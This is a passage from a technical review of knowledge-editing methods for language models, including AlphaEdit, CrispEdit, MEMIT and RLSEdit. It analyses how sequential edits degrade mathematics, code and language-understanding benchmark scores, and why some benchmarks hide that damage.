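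If every item behaved like this, a capability curve would stay level for a long time and then drop quickly. But items in real tests have different margins, so some answers should become wrong early. If the margins follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, accuracy is 97.7%. Lowering every margin by 0.5 reduces accuracy to 93.3%, a drop that would be detectable on a test with 1,000 items.

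The score can stay level in two other cases. If edits halve every margin, no answer changes. If edits push margins up and down at random, some wrong answers become right. When 60 answers in 1,000 go from right to wrong and 50 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only one percentage point, although 110 answers have changed. Researchers could detect these offsetting changes by counting changed answers, which takes no extra computation.

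Generative tests could fall first because a worked solution contains many token choices, and the one with the smallest margin can ruin it. This applies even when the model writes its most probable token at every step, as in many papers, so that each choice depends only on which option comes first, as a label does. Suppose an edit lowers every margin by 1. The film review with a margin of 2.20 keeps its label, but a solution with ten decisive tokens fails if just one of them had a margin of 0.8. If the tester instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, as Chen and colleagues did for HumanEval, smaller margins affect the score directly.

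A model's probabilities can change a lot while its answers stay the same. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, found that Llama 3 8B gives facts from its original training an average probability of 0.49, but gives facts edited in with EMMET, a batch version of ROME, an average of 0.99. That average drops to 0.61 if the search for the new value stops around when the new answer becomes the most probable. An efficacy score would count edits at either probability as successes. But stopping early delayed the fall in the average score on the six usual capability tests for MEMIT and AlphaEdit, so the excess probability probably did some harm.

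### Chance floors and constant answers

Because a constant "yes" earns a respectable F1 on MRPC, a model that has lost all ability to recognize paraphrases can seem to have kept most of it. Suppose that in 100 pairs the original model labels 62 of the 68 paraphrases and 22 of the 32 other pairs correctly. Retention after a complete collapse into "yes" then depends on the measure:

| Measure | Before editing | Always "yes" | Retention |
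|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for "yes" only | 88.6 | 81.0 | 91% |
| Accuracy | 84.0 | 68.0 | 81% |
| F1 weighted by how common each label is | 83.7 | 55.0 | 66% |
| Plain average of the two F1 scores | 81.0 | 40.5 | 50% |

The right answer is arguably zero in every row, since an edited model that ignores its input has no skill left to measure. Subtracting the chance floor from both scores before dividing them gives that result:

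$$\text{corrected retention} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{floor}}{\text{score before} - \text{floor}}$$

Floors also hide smaller losses. Imagine a model that knows the answer to a share $a$ of the items and guesses on the rest, with a chance $f$ of guessing right. Its score is

$$s = f + (1-f)\,a$$

Suppose editing reduces $a$ from 60% to 45%, a loss of a quarter. The score on a two-option test falls from 80% to 72.5%, so retention is 91%. On a four-option test such as MMLU, it falls from 70% to about 59%, and retention is 84%. On GSM8K or HumanEval, where guessing almost never works, it falls from 60% to 45%, and retention is 75%, the same as for $a$ itself. The model lost the same share of every ability, but the raw scores make mathematics and code look worst affected.

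*EngramEdit* (2026), which stores edits in lookup vectors for short word sequences, reports that the average F1 over the six tasks stayed above 96% of its original value through 5,000 edits. If such an average started at 70 and the floor were 43, the figure for random labels, 96% retention would mean a corrected retention of about 90%. The MRPC score also fell more than the others, which the average hides.

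Test designers can make the floor easier to see. Gupta and colleagues drew 100 items for each of the six tasks, balanced them across the possible answers and reported accuracy. A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores 50% on a two-label task and 25% on MMLU, and readers don't need to work out which version of F1 applies. They also put solved examples in the prompt so that the original model would start well above the floor.

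But a floor only makes losses smaller, so it can't explain a two-option score that starts at 80% and stays within a point of it. Under the formula above, losing a quarter of the underlying ability would lower that score by 7.5 points. A floor also doesn't hold when a model no longer produces readable labels, as the near-zero scores of older editing methods show. The explanation works best for models that begin close to the floor, and for MRPC and CoLA scores that give credit for the more common label.

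### What a preservation set covers

The reasons so far concern how tests measure damage, but edits may also damage some skills more than others, because methods such as AlphaEdit protect only what their preservation sets cover. Fang and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's projection protects "the general capability learned from this knowledge's corpus". That corpus is Wikipedia, and Llama 3 learned most of its programming from other sources.

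In Llama 3 8B, the keys that AlphaEdit works with have 14,336 dimensions, so 100,000 Wikipedia keys probably make at least slight use of almost every direction. The cutoff determines which directions count as unused. Suppose Wikipedia keys extend so little along one direction that it falls below the cutoff, but keys from Python code extend ten times as far. Any change to the weights along that direction would then move the layer's output ten times as far on code as on Wikipedia text. GLUE sentences come largely from news, reviews and other ordinary prose, so their keys are likely to resemble the protected Wikipedia keys more closely than code keys do.

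If code and math scores fall because the preservation set covers those skills poorly, an edited model should struggle even with short programming and arithmetic questions, and adding code to the set should help. If they fall because small errors compound over a long answer, there is no reason to expect either result.

CrispEdit is the best evidence against this explanation, because it also relies on Wikipedia text, yet the edited model keeps its mathematics score. Ikram and colleagues fine-tune five layers, but before each step they remove the parts of the change that would most affect the model's predictions on a Wikipedia sample. They identify those parts from the curvature of the loss, which measures how steeply the model's error rises as the weights move in each direction. In tests with samples of 10 to 100,000 texts, 100 were enough to preserve the model's general abilities. Without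 removing these parts of the change, those abilities suffered badly.

Such a small sample could protect arithmetic if most of the sensitive directions are used for every kind of text. Ending a sentence or copying a number from an earlier line is useful in both word problems and encyclopedia articles. But GSM8K problems are ordinary English with small numbers, so they are an easy case. Ikram and colleagues didn't test code, which looks much less like Wikipedia.

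Ikram and colleagues also prove that, for the same texts and the same layer, every change that an exact version of AlphaEdit's rule allows is safe by CrispEdit's measure. If a change leaves the layer's output exactly as it was on every sampled text, the model's predictions on those texts can't change either. CrispEdit allows other changes as well, because a layer's output can change without affecting any prediction. Ikram and colleagues argue that AlphaEdit's rule leaves too little room for edits, so in practice the cutoff has to be loose and the protection is only approximate.

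On that account, AlphaEdit's losses come from the loose cutoff rather than the choice of text. The two methods also change different layers of Llama 3 8B, with CrispEdit working on layers 19 to 23 and AlphaEdit on layers 4 to 8. A controlled test would keep the method, layers and cutoff fixed and change only the preservation text. Until someone runs it, poor coverage remains a reasonable explanation for lost programming ability and a weaker one for word problems.

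### Facts and procedures

In *CaPEdit*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) distinguish factual knowledge, which is local and quick to change, from procedural knowledge, which guides how a model carries out a task. The model acquires procedural knowledge gradually, and Wu and colleagues argue that rapid edits can't reliably update it. For example, it is factual knowledge that the US Senate has 100 members, but turning "three-fifths of the Senate" into 60 votes takes procedural knowledge that no single sentence in the training data contains.

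The CaPEdit paper attributes an important part of the damage from sequential editing to this difference in speed. Each edit corrects a fact immediately, while the procedures that depend on the same weights have no chance to adjust. CaPEdit therefore works on two timescales. It builds up a procedural signal across successive edits and combines that signal with the new fact each time it changes the weights. Its training rewards both the success of each edit and the state of the model over a whole sequence.

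Wu and colleagues report that CaPEdit improves the preservation of capabilities by 49.78%. The theory depends on procedures deteriorating faster than facts, but this figure can't show that because it combines all the capabilities they consider. A method could also preserve more ability simply because its extra training signal discourages large changes to the weights, whatever kind of knowledge that signal represents.

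The bigger difficulty is that the distinction doesn't match the division between label tests and generative tests. Deciding whether one sentence implies another is also a procedure, since a model can't look up the answer to a new RTE item any more than to a new word problem. If edits damaged procedures in general, most GLUE scores should fall along with mathematics, while the more factual parts of MMLU should hold up. The theory can explain level GLUE scores only with an additional claim, such as that short procedures survive better than long ones, which would make it hard to distinguish from compounding.

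### The case that damage reaches everything

There is also a good argument that level GLUE scores should be reassuring. All tasks share the same layers, so if edits seriously disturb those layers, every score should suffer. Gupta and colleagues describe one way this happens. The vector from which a model predicts its next token is a sum of the contributions of all its layers:

$$h^L = h^0 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} a^i + \sum_{i=1}^{L} m^i$$

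$h^0$ represents the input token, and $a^i$ and $m^i$ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks in layer $i$. The model rescales this sum before choosing a token, so the sum's direction matters more than its length. If the edited layers contribute a vector of length 1 and the other terms add up to a perpendicular vector of length 10, the sum points about 6° away from the second vector. If edits make the first vector ten times as long, that angle grows to 45°.

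Gupta and colleagues measured the change in Llama 3 8B on 30,000 Wikipedia examples. Before editing, the feed-forward block in layer 8 accounted for about 1% of the total length of all the contributions. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, its share was almost 40%, and the five edited layers together accounted for 85%. Such a model could not work normally on any task that depends on the rest of the network. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing* (2026) also shows that, in both Llama 3 and GPT-J, edit success declines as the weights grow.

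To test for more than a correlation, Gupta and colleagues added a penalty to MEMIT that limits the size of the weight change. Combined with early stopping, the penalty kept the average score on the six usual tasks near its original level through 10,000 edits. This is good evidence that growing weights cause general damage, but it does not show whether mathematics and code recovered as well. In one CrispEdit comparison, sequential fine-tuning on CounterFact lowered four of the five capability scores together, with MMLU at 33.4% and GSM8K at zero. Only TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, stayed level.

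The argument is much stronger for severe damage than for mild damage. After 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, the share of layer 8 had risen only from 1% to 7%. A disturbance of that size could slightly raise the error rate on every token in every task, and scores on a label test might then stay level while long solutions failed.

Mathematics scores may not be the first to fall, either. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit deliberately change layers that matter for recalling facts, so tests that depend heavily on recall might be the most affected. Many MMLU questions depend on recall, whereas a GSM8K question usually includes most of the facts needed to answer it. MMLU scores did fall early in Suresh and Hariharan's replication of AlphaEdit. Some language-understanding tests could therefore reveal damage earlier than mathematics tests, which would weaken the case against using them.

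Teacher forcing inflates scores for edited facts, but it could help separate these explanations. A researcher could give an edited model a correct GSM8K solution up to the result of one step, check whether the model predicts that result, and repeat this for every step. If the model gets nearly all the steps right this way but fails when it writes the whole solution itself, compounding errors are the likely cause. If it can no longer multiply 12 by 3 even when given the correct earlier steps, the edits have damaged the skill itself.

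## Studies that measured mathematics alongside language understanding

When Ikram and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on 3,000 facts in sequence, its MMLU score fell only from 69.5 to 68.8, but its GSM8K score fell from 73.5 to 6.5. A model can therefore keep its score on a language-understanding test while losing nearly all of its measured ability in mathematics. Models edited with other methods in the same comparison kept both scores or lost both, so whether a stable MMLU score indicates preserved mathematical ability depends on the editing method.

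### The CrispEdit experiment

Ikram and colleagues compared CrispEdit with eight other methods. They made 3,000 edits from each of three datasets (ZsRE, CounterFact and WikiBigEdit), starting from the unedited model each time. They then tested general capabilities with GSM8K, with eight worked solutions in the prompt, IFEval, and three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and TruthfulQA. The standard versions of these multiple-choice tests are scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options, without having it write an answer.

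Three of the methods are new here. Adam-NSCL fine-tunes the model under a restriction much like AlphaEdit's. LocBF-FT fine-tunes one carefully chosen layer. UltraEdit calculates its weight changes from running statistics of the model's internal states. The table gives the scores after the ZsRE edits.

| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 69.5 | 73.5 | 69.3 | 58.0 | 50.7 |
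| CrispEdit | 69.5 | 76.0 | 67.9 | 55.0 | 50.5 |
| CrispEdit, sequential | 67.8 | 74.0 | 70.2 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| LocBF-FT | 69.5 | 75.5 | 70.1 | 54.0 | 51.6 |
| UltraEdit | 69.3 | 73.0 | 72.5 | 54.5 | 51.8 |
| LoRA | 67.8 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| LoRA, sequential | 67.3 | 67.0 | 64.6 | 47.0 | 56.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.3 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 43.0 | 48.7 |
| Adam-NSCL | 69.2 | 39.5 | 29.6 | 42.0 | 50.8 |
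| Fine-tuning, sequential | 68.8 | 6.5 | 19.4 | 40.5 | 52.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 52.7 | 45.5 | 47.7 | 40.5 | 46.3 |
| MEMIT | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.5 | 51.3 |
| MEND | 22.9 | 0.0 | 18.2 | 26.0 | 0.0 |

Ikram and colleagues used 200 examples per task, so one GSM8K problem is worth half a point and a score of 73.5 has a standard error of about 3 points. The MMLU scores aren't all multiples of half a point, so that test must have used more questions. The program probably applied the 200-example limit to each of MMLU's 57 subjects, which would give about 9,000 questions and a standard error of half a point. The small GSM8K differences near the top of the table are within sampling error, but the falls of 24 and 67 points are too large to be due to chance.

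TruthfulQA does not reveal the damage here. The model that MEMIT ruined scores 51.3 on it, slightly more than the unedited model. On IFEval, a badly damaged model can still score well above zero, because almost any text satisfies an instruction such as "don't use a comma". The model edited with MEND solves no math problems but still scores 18.2 on IFEval, so the 19.4 for sequential fine-tuning probably reflects almost no ability to follow instructions.

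### Three outcomes

CrispEdit, LocBF-FT, UltraEdit and LoRA all preserve MMLU and GSM8K scores. The only doubtful case is sequential LoRA, which scored 67.0 on GSM8K, but the gap is small for a test of 200 problems and the method scored 71.0 on each of the other two datasets. A method that preserves both scores can still edit poorly. Only 20% of UltraEdit's ZsRE edits worked when the model had to write the answer itself.

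MMLU and GSM8K scores both fall with MEMIT, MEND and AlphaEdit. MEMIT and MEND destroyed the model, and all five of MEND's scores are identical across the three datasets, as if the model gave the same output whatever the question. AlphaEdit did partial damage, and surprisingly similar amounts on the two benchmarks. Its MMLU score is 27.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 44.5 points for the unedited model, so it kept 62% of the score above chance. It also kept 62% of the GSM8K score, which needs no correction for guessing. On CounterFact it kept 50% for MMLU and 51% for GSM8K, and on WikiBigEdit 75% and 79%.

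In this experiment, MMLU was a good guide to the mathematics score once the score expected from guessing was subtracted. If AlphaEdit mainly caused small errors that build up over long solutions, GSM8K should have fallen much further than MMLU.

Fine-tuning, sequential fine-tuning and Adam-NSCL all reduce mathematics scores but barely change MMLU scores, so a study that used only MMLU would have missed the damage. After editing, models keep at least 98% of their original margin above chance on MMLU, but on GSM8K they keep only 68%, 9% and 54%, respectively.

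The damage also showed up on a multiple-choice test, ARC-Challenge, where scores fell by 15 to 17.5 points with the same three methods. One possible reason is that the standard version of ARC-Challenge compares the probabilities of whole answers, such as "the Moon's gravity", while MMLU compares single letters. Fine-tuning on thousands of short factual answers could change the probabilities a model assigns to phrases after a question without changing its choice among four letters.

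### Does the pattern repeat?

| Method | CounterFact: MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval | WikiBigEdit: MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 69.5 | 73.5 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| UltraEdit | 69.2 | 74.0 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 74.5 | 67.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 67.4 | 18.0 | 22.7 | 69.5 | 59.0 | 49.4 |
| Adam-NSCL | 68.6 | 16.5 | 22.8 | 69.2 | 39.0 | 45.3 |
| Fine-tuning, sequential | 33.4 | 0.0 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 29.5 | 34.5 |
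| AlphaEdit | 47.4 | 37.5 | 32.9 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 61.6 |
| MEMIT | 24.6 | 0.0 | 18.6 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 13.6 |

The three methods that damaged only mathematics on ZsRE did the same in five of the six new cases. The exception was sequential fine-tuning on CounterFact, which did enough damage to lower MMLU scores too. For every method that caused partial damage, CounterFact edits did the most harm and WikiBigEdit edits the least. This may be partly because CounterFact's facts are false and so conflict with what the model has learned.

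Methods differ in many ways at once, but two of Ikram and colleagues' experiments each change only one setting of CrispEdit. The first varies $\gamma$, the share of the total curvature that the method protects. With CounterFact edits, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.6 to 0.5 reduced MMLU from 69.7 to 68.5 and GSM8K from 75.0 to 43.5. Ikram and colleagues describe CrispEdit as reasonably robust even at $\gamma = 0.5$. That description fits MMLU and the other two datasets, but hardly fits a loss of more than 30 points in mathematics.

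The second experiment varies the number of Wikipedia texts in the preservation set:

| Texts in the preservation set | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 69.3 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| 10 | 69.1 | 57.5 | 48.8 |
| 50 | 69.3 | 74.0 | 68.3 |
| 100 | 69.4 | 75.0 | 68.1 |
| 100,000 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 68.3 |

Someone who tuned this setting with MMLU would conclude that the preservation set does nothing. Only GSM8K and IFEval show that it matters.

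The results for a smaller model, Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, are less consistent. Before editing, it scored 61.9 on MMLU and 58.0 on GSM8K. Adam-NSCL again left MMLU almost unchanged, between 59.3 and 62.3, while GSM8K fell to 32.0, 4.5 and 33.0 on the three datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered both scores. After WikiBigEdit edits, the model kept 79% of its above-chance MMLU score and 90% of its GSM8K score. A mathematics test can also miss some damage that MMLU detects. On ZsRE, CrispEdit lowered MMLU by four points but did not lower GSM8K.

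Ikram and colleagues ran no GLUE task, so their results are only indirect evidence about GLUE. They do show directly that MMLU, one of the six usual tests in editing papers, can miss a collapse in mathematics. GLUE's sentiment and paraphrase tasks could reasonably be expected to miss it too, because they demand less knowledge than exam questions. But a fine-tuned model that keeps repeating itself might still fail a GLUE task if it has to write the label.

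### NMKE: mathematics falls faster

In *Edit Less, Achieve More*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced NMKE, which builds on AlphaEdit but changes only some of the neurons in each edited layer. NMKE estimates how much each neuron raises the probability of the target answer, then edits those that help on most prompts in a batch or help strongly on at least one.

The researchers edited Llama 3 8B Instruct one fact at a time and tested it on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (five-option questions about everyday situations), BBH (hard logic and language puzzles, given here without solved examples) and a code test. The table omits the code results.

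| Edits and method | MMLU | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 ZsRE edits, NMKE | 59 | 64 | 68 | 40 |
| 5,000 ZsRE edits, NMKE | 53 | 40 | 62 | 35 |
| 3,000 CounterFact edits, NMKE | 59 | 67 | 65 | 39 |
| 3,000 ZsRE edits, AlphaEdit | 26 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| 5,000 ZsRE edits, AlphaEdit | 27 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 3,000 CounterFact edits, AlphaEdit | 23 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

After 2,000 ZsRE edits with NMKE, the model scored about 61 on MMLU and about 70 on GSM8K. Between 3,000 and 5,000 edits, MMLU fell six points and GSM8K fell 24. Guessing keeps multiple-choice scores from falling to zero, but that explains only part of this difference. After subtracting the score expected from guessing, the model kept 82% of its MMLU score and 88% of its CommonsenseQA score over the same interval, compared with 63% for GSM8K. Unlike fine-tuning, NMKE lowers MMLU, so a careful reader of the MMLU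 scores would notice the damage but underestimate the loss in mathematics.

After enough edits with AlphaEdit, the model fails completely on both kinds of test. Its multiple-choice scores fall to the level of guessing (25% for MMLU and 20% for CommonsenseQA), and its GSM8K score falls to zero. Liu and colleagues found that the GSM8K score was already zero after 1,500 edits, although the model still gave the new answer for 62% of the ZsRE edits and 71% of the CounterFact edits.

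These AlphaEdit results are much worse than those of Ikram and colleagues, who still measured 45.5 on GSM8K after 3,000 edits. Batch size may explain some of the gap. Liu and colleagues found that after 2,000 sequential edits, 68% of AlphaEdit's edits worked when applied four at a time, compared with 32% when applied one at a time.

### The 2024 studies

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* that editing affects a model's different abilities roughly equally. This is the most direct published claim against the idea that editing harms mathematical ability more than other abilities. They applied CounterFact edits one at a time and used complete test sets, including all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, so their mathematics scores are more precise than CrispEdit's. The model had to write its answer in all four tests below.

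| Model | Edits | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 45.9 | 14.4 | 40.0 | 59.2 |
| | 20, ROME | 44.2 | 14.9 | 38.2 | 56.3 |
| | 50, ROME | 27.0 | 4.2 | 28.4 | 20.3 |
| | 50, MEMIT | 45.7 | 15.1 | 39.3 | 59.1 |
| | 100, MEMIT | 44.3 | 9.9 | 37.7 | 53.7 |
| | 500, MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 62.3 | 40.0 | 56.7 | 69.5 |
| | 50, ROME | 38.6 | 16.7 | 38.4 | 41.9 |
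| | 50, MEMIT | 62.1 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 69.5 |
| | 100, MEMIT | 24.6 | 1.7 | 7.7 | 31.8 |

Mathematics scores fell more than language-understanding scores after some edits but not others. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama 2 lost almost a third of its GSM8K score but less than 4% of its MMLU score, or about 8% of the part above chance. The fall in GSM8K, from 14.4 to 9.9, is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be noise. After 20 ROME edits, MMLU, BBH and CommonsenseQA each dropped by two or three points, while GSM8K didn't drop. After 50 ROME edits to Mistral, every score fell sharply.

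"Roughly equal" is a fair summary of what happens when a model collapses, but it gives little information about the earlier stage, when one score has started to fall and another hasn't. With MEMIT on Mistral, this stage lies somewhere between 50 and 100 edits, a range in which Li and colleagues took no measurements.

They also found that chat models, which have extra training in following instructions, lose ability more slowly. The GSM8K scores partly support this. The chat version of Llama 2 dropped only from 20.3 to 18.5 after 100 MEMIT edits, but the same number reduced the instruction-tuned Mistral to zero on every test. The ROME scores for the Llama 2 chat model almost exactly match those of the base model, even after a single edit, so someone may have tested the wrong model.

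Gu and colleagues tested edited models on both GSM8K and two GLUE tasks, a comparison CrispEdit lacks, but they published the results only as curves. Another limitation is that one of their models, GPT-2 XL, solves just 1.4% of GSM8K according to Li and colleagues. Their results do give a reason not to assume that GLUE is insensitive to edits. On GPT-2 XL, their add-on RECT protected summarization and question answering, but they report that sentiment analysis, one of the two GLUE tasks, remained a challenge.

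### Lost arithmetic or broken answers

A GSM8K score can fall because the model can no longer calculate, or because it no longer writes answers in a form that the test program can read. A little extra training might restore an answer format more easily than a lost skill. MMLU requires no writing, so a formatting problem could lower a model's GSM8K score without affecting its MMLU score.

There is good reason to suspect that problems with output format contributed to the fine-tuned models' lower GSM8K scores. In every CrispEdit result where GSM8K fell substantially, IFEval fell too, and IFEval requires no arithmetic. Ikram and colleagues also publish samples of the edited models' output, including answers about the conservation status of a bird, the Cebu flowerpecker. The right answer is "endangered species", and the models edited by fine-tuning and Adam-NSCL repeated this phrase until they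 ran out of space. Adam-NSCL's model reproduced 98.8% of the ZsRE edits when the correct text was supplied, but 16.6% when it had to write the answers itself.

The edits themselves could teach a model to answer without working through the problem. Each ZsRE example pairs a question with an answer of a few words, so a model fine-tuned on 3,000 of them practices only short, immediate answers. It might then reply to a word problem with just a number, or begin a solution and get stuck repeating itself. This is a guess, because nobody has published these models' GSM8K solutions.

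Some evidence suggests that broken formatting doesn't fully explain the lower scores. Scores also fell on ARC-Challenge, where the model writes nothing. The model edited with AlphaEdit gave short, tidy answers to both sample questions ("mezzo-soprano" and "endangered") but still lost more than a third of its GSM8K score. It lost an equal share of its MMLU score, so broken formatting is unlikely to be the main cause of its decline.

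A stable MMLU score can't prove that a model's arithmetic is intact either. Mathematics and statistics make up only about 8% of MMLU's questions. If a model got 45% of those right before editing and 25% afterward, which is what guessing would score, its overall score would drop by just 1.6 points. Adam-NSCL's model lost 1.3 points on MMLU after 10,000 ZsRE edits, by which point its GSM8K score had fallen to 2.0. The model could therefore have lost nearly all the mathematical ability that MMLU measures, even though its overall score changed little.

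Li and colleagues do print worked solutions, and these suggest a third explanation. In their sample problem, a program gets 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer than that in the third. The total is 60 + 180 + 126 = 366, and the unedited Llama 2 gets it right. The edited models answered as follows:

| Method | After 50 edits | After 100 edits |
|---|---|---|
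| ROME | Multiplies 3 by 3 and answers 9 | Repeats "4." and "4.8." |
| MEMIT | Finds 180 and 126, forgets the first month and answers 306 | Finds 180 and 126, adds nothing and answers 126 |

The last ROME answer is clearly broken. The answers after MEMIT edits are readable, and the multiplication for both monthly figures is correct, but the model no longer adds up all three months. A test of short sums would not detect this error, nor would a check that the answer ends in a number. This is only one math problem, though, and Llama 2's overall GSM8K score was still normal after 50 MEMIT edits.

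Formatting failures can also affect short answers. In an unedited Llama 2 7B, Liu and colleagues switched off ten neurons chosen because they were active across many subjects. Accuracy on college biology questions from MMLU fell from 37.5% to 4.2%, far below chance, and the model produced brackets, stop words and corrupted symbols instead of a letter. Damage to a very small part of a network can evidently stop it from giving readable answers.

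Researchers could separate these explanations without running new edits. The test program that Ikram and colleagues used can extract a GSM8K answer in two ways, by looking for a set phrase such as "The answer is" or by taking the last number in the text. A large gap between the two scores would suggest a problem with the answer format. MMLU's scores for individual mathematics subjects, which the program already calculates, would show whether the model can still solve short problems. Researchers could also read fifty of the failed solutions.

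### Models that reason before they answer

The difference between the two kinds of test largely disappears for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before each answer. Errors can accumulate even on a multiple-choice question, because the model may write hundreds of words before it picks a letter.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) tests edited reasoning models on several mathematics benchmarks and on ARC-Challenge, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). After 100 edits, accuracy was close to zero with most methods that change the weights, while AlphaEdit was relatively resilient. The paper suggests that accuracy fell because knowledge in reasoning models may be more spread out and because these models depend more on keeping track of a long text.

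Both causes are plausible, but the result doesn't show that reasoning models are more fragile than others. Li and colleagues found that 100 ROME edits also cut the scores of Llama 2 and Mistral, which are not reasoning models, to almost nothing. If the near-zero scores include the multiple-choice tests, they suggest that the models often failed to reach any answer, because guessing would earn 25% on GPQA-Diamond.

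A correct final answer can also hide damage in reasoning models that take both images and text. *CRANE* (2026) argues that standard evaluations missed several failures in these models because they did not assess the reasoning. It uses another language model to read the entire chain of thought and score it on separate measures, including whether the edit succeeded in a grounded way and whether the output kept its required structure. Its own editing method looks facts up in an external store and leaves the weights unchanged. Separate scores would be useful for ordinary models as well. If GSM8K results included one score for readability and another for correct steps, it would be much easier to tell what fine-tuning had broken.

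## Studies that measured code generation after editing

Researchers have measured code generation after two kinds of edit. Some wrote encyclopedic facts into a general-purpose model and then had it write programs, to test directly whether factual edits damage its code. Others edited the programming knowledge in code models. The code-model studies give much more detail about how programs fail, but they don't test how thousands of encyclopedic edits affect code generation.

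### Ten thousand facts in a general-purpose model

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, applied 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. They tested the model before editing and after every 2,000 edits on five GLUE tasks, MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and MBPP, so the GLUE and code scores come from the same edited models. They did this to evaluate their own method, RLSEdit, which chooses the weights $W$ after batch $t$ to minimize

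$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\|WK_i - V_i\|^2 + \lambda^2\|W-W_0\|^2 + \mu^2\|WK_0-V_0\|^2$$

Here $K_i$ and $V_i$ hold the keys and new values of batch $i$, and $W_0$ is the original weight matrix. The first term covers every edit so far, the second limits the distance from the original weights, and the third limits errors on the preservation set. RLSEdit therefore always measures change from the original model, whereas MEMIT preserves the errors of earlier batches.

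RLSEdit doesn't have to solve the whole problem again for each batch. It computes the new weights from the previous ones:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + (V_t - W_{t-1}K_t)K_t^TS_t^{-1}, \qquad S_t = \lambda^2 I + \mu^2K_0K_0^T + \sum_{i=1}^{t}K_iK_i^T$$

RLSEdit is closely related to AlphaEdit. If $\lambda$ is 1 and $\mu$ grows without limit, its formula becomes AlphaEdit's with a cutoff of zero. With ordinary settings, AlphaEdit leaves rarely used directions below its cutoff free to change, while RLSEdit penalizes changes to them in proportion to their use. If Python code uses some of these directions heavily, that penalty could protect programming ability that AlphaEdit leaves exposed.

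The $\lambda$ term also gives a guarantee for keys that no sample covers. At $W = W_0$ both penalties are zero, so the objective equals the total error of the unedited model on the new facts. The minimum can't be higher than that. It follows that for any key $b$, from code or anything else,

$$\|(W_t - W_0)b\| \le \frac{\|b\|}{\lambda}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\|W_0K_i - V_i\|^2}$$

The limit is loose and grows roughly with the square root of the number of edits. It also depends on $\lambda$, which Wang and colleagues set to 3 for Llama 3 and to zero for Qwen2.5 7B, which removes the guarantee for Qwen. They tested general capability only on Llama 3, so their results can't show whether this term is what protects code.

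### What the curves show

Wang and colleagues plot the capability scores as curves and don't give the values in a table. Readers can see which method does better and roughly when a model fails, but they can't calculate retention precisely. This report's table lists their description of the curves alongside the factual scores after all 10,000 edits.

| Method | Capability scores on Llama 3 8B | Efficacy | Specificity | Fluency |
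|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLSEdit | Best of the five throughout | 89.9 | 60.6 | 616 |
| AlphaEdit | Competitive at first, sharp drop after about 8,000 edits | 66.8 | 51.8 | 490 |
| Fine-tuning | Rapid decline | 74.8 | 39.7 | 342 |
| MEMIT | Rapid decline | 49.7 | 51.5 | 323 |
| ROME | Rapid decline | 47.6 | 52.5 | 465 |

Wang and colleagues describe a single turning point for AlphaEdit, after which scores fall on the GLUE tasks, mathematics and code. This is some evidence that serious damage affects every skill. But the checkpoints are 2,000 edits apart, so they show little about which skill declines first. If HumanEval scores began to fall after 8,200 edits and GLUE scores after 9,700, both declines would first appear at the same checkpoint.

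After the full sequence of AlphaEdit updates, Llama 3's specificity score was 51.8, close to the 50 expected of a ruined model, so the damage was clear without a code test. A code test would have been most useful earlier, while the model still looked healthy, and exact scores from that stage would help most.

The sharp drop may also be limited to Llama 3. On Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaEdit finished the same 10,000 edits with scores of 94.1 for efficacy, 75.3 for specificity and 624 for fluency, level with RLSEdit on efficacy and fluency and slightly ahead on specificity. The edited Qwen model still wrote fluently and got most neighbouring facts right, so a code test would have been a useful check for a hidden loss of programming ability, but Wang and colleagues did not run one.

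### One function at six checkpoints

Wang and colleagues also print the programs that the edited models wrote for the first problem in HumanEval. The function, `has_close_elements`, takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and should return `True` if any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold and `False` otherwise. The unedited Llama 3 solved it by checking each pair of numbers once to see whether their difference was below the threshold.

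With AlphaEdit, the program was still correct after 2,000 edits. After 4,000 and 6,000 edits, the model wrote `<=` instead of `<`. After 8,000, it used `<` again, but its inner loop started from the beginning of the list, so the program also compared each number with itself. After 10,000 edits, the output was almost empty and wouldn't run.

The list `[0.0, 0.5]` with a threshold of 0.5 shows how these versions differ. The two numbers are 0.5 apart. The correct program checks whether that difference is less than 0.5, finds that it isn't, and returns `False`. The version with `<=` checks whether the difference is less than or equal to 0.5 and returns `True`. The 8,000-edit version returns `True` before it compares the two numbers, because it first compares 0.0 with itself and finds a difference of zero, which is below the threshold.

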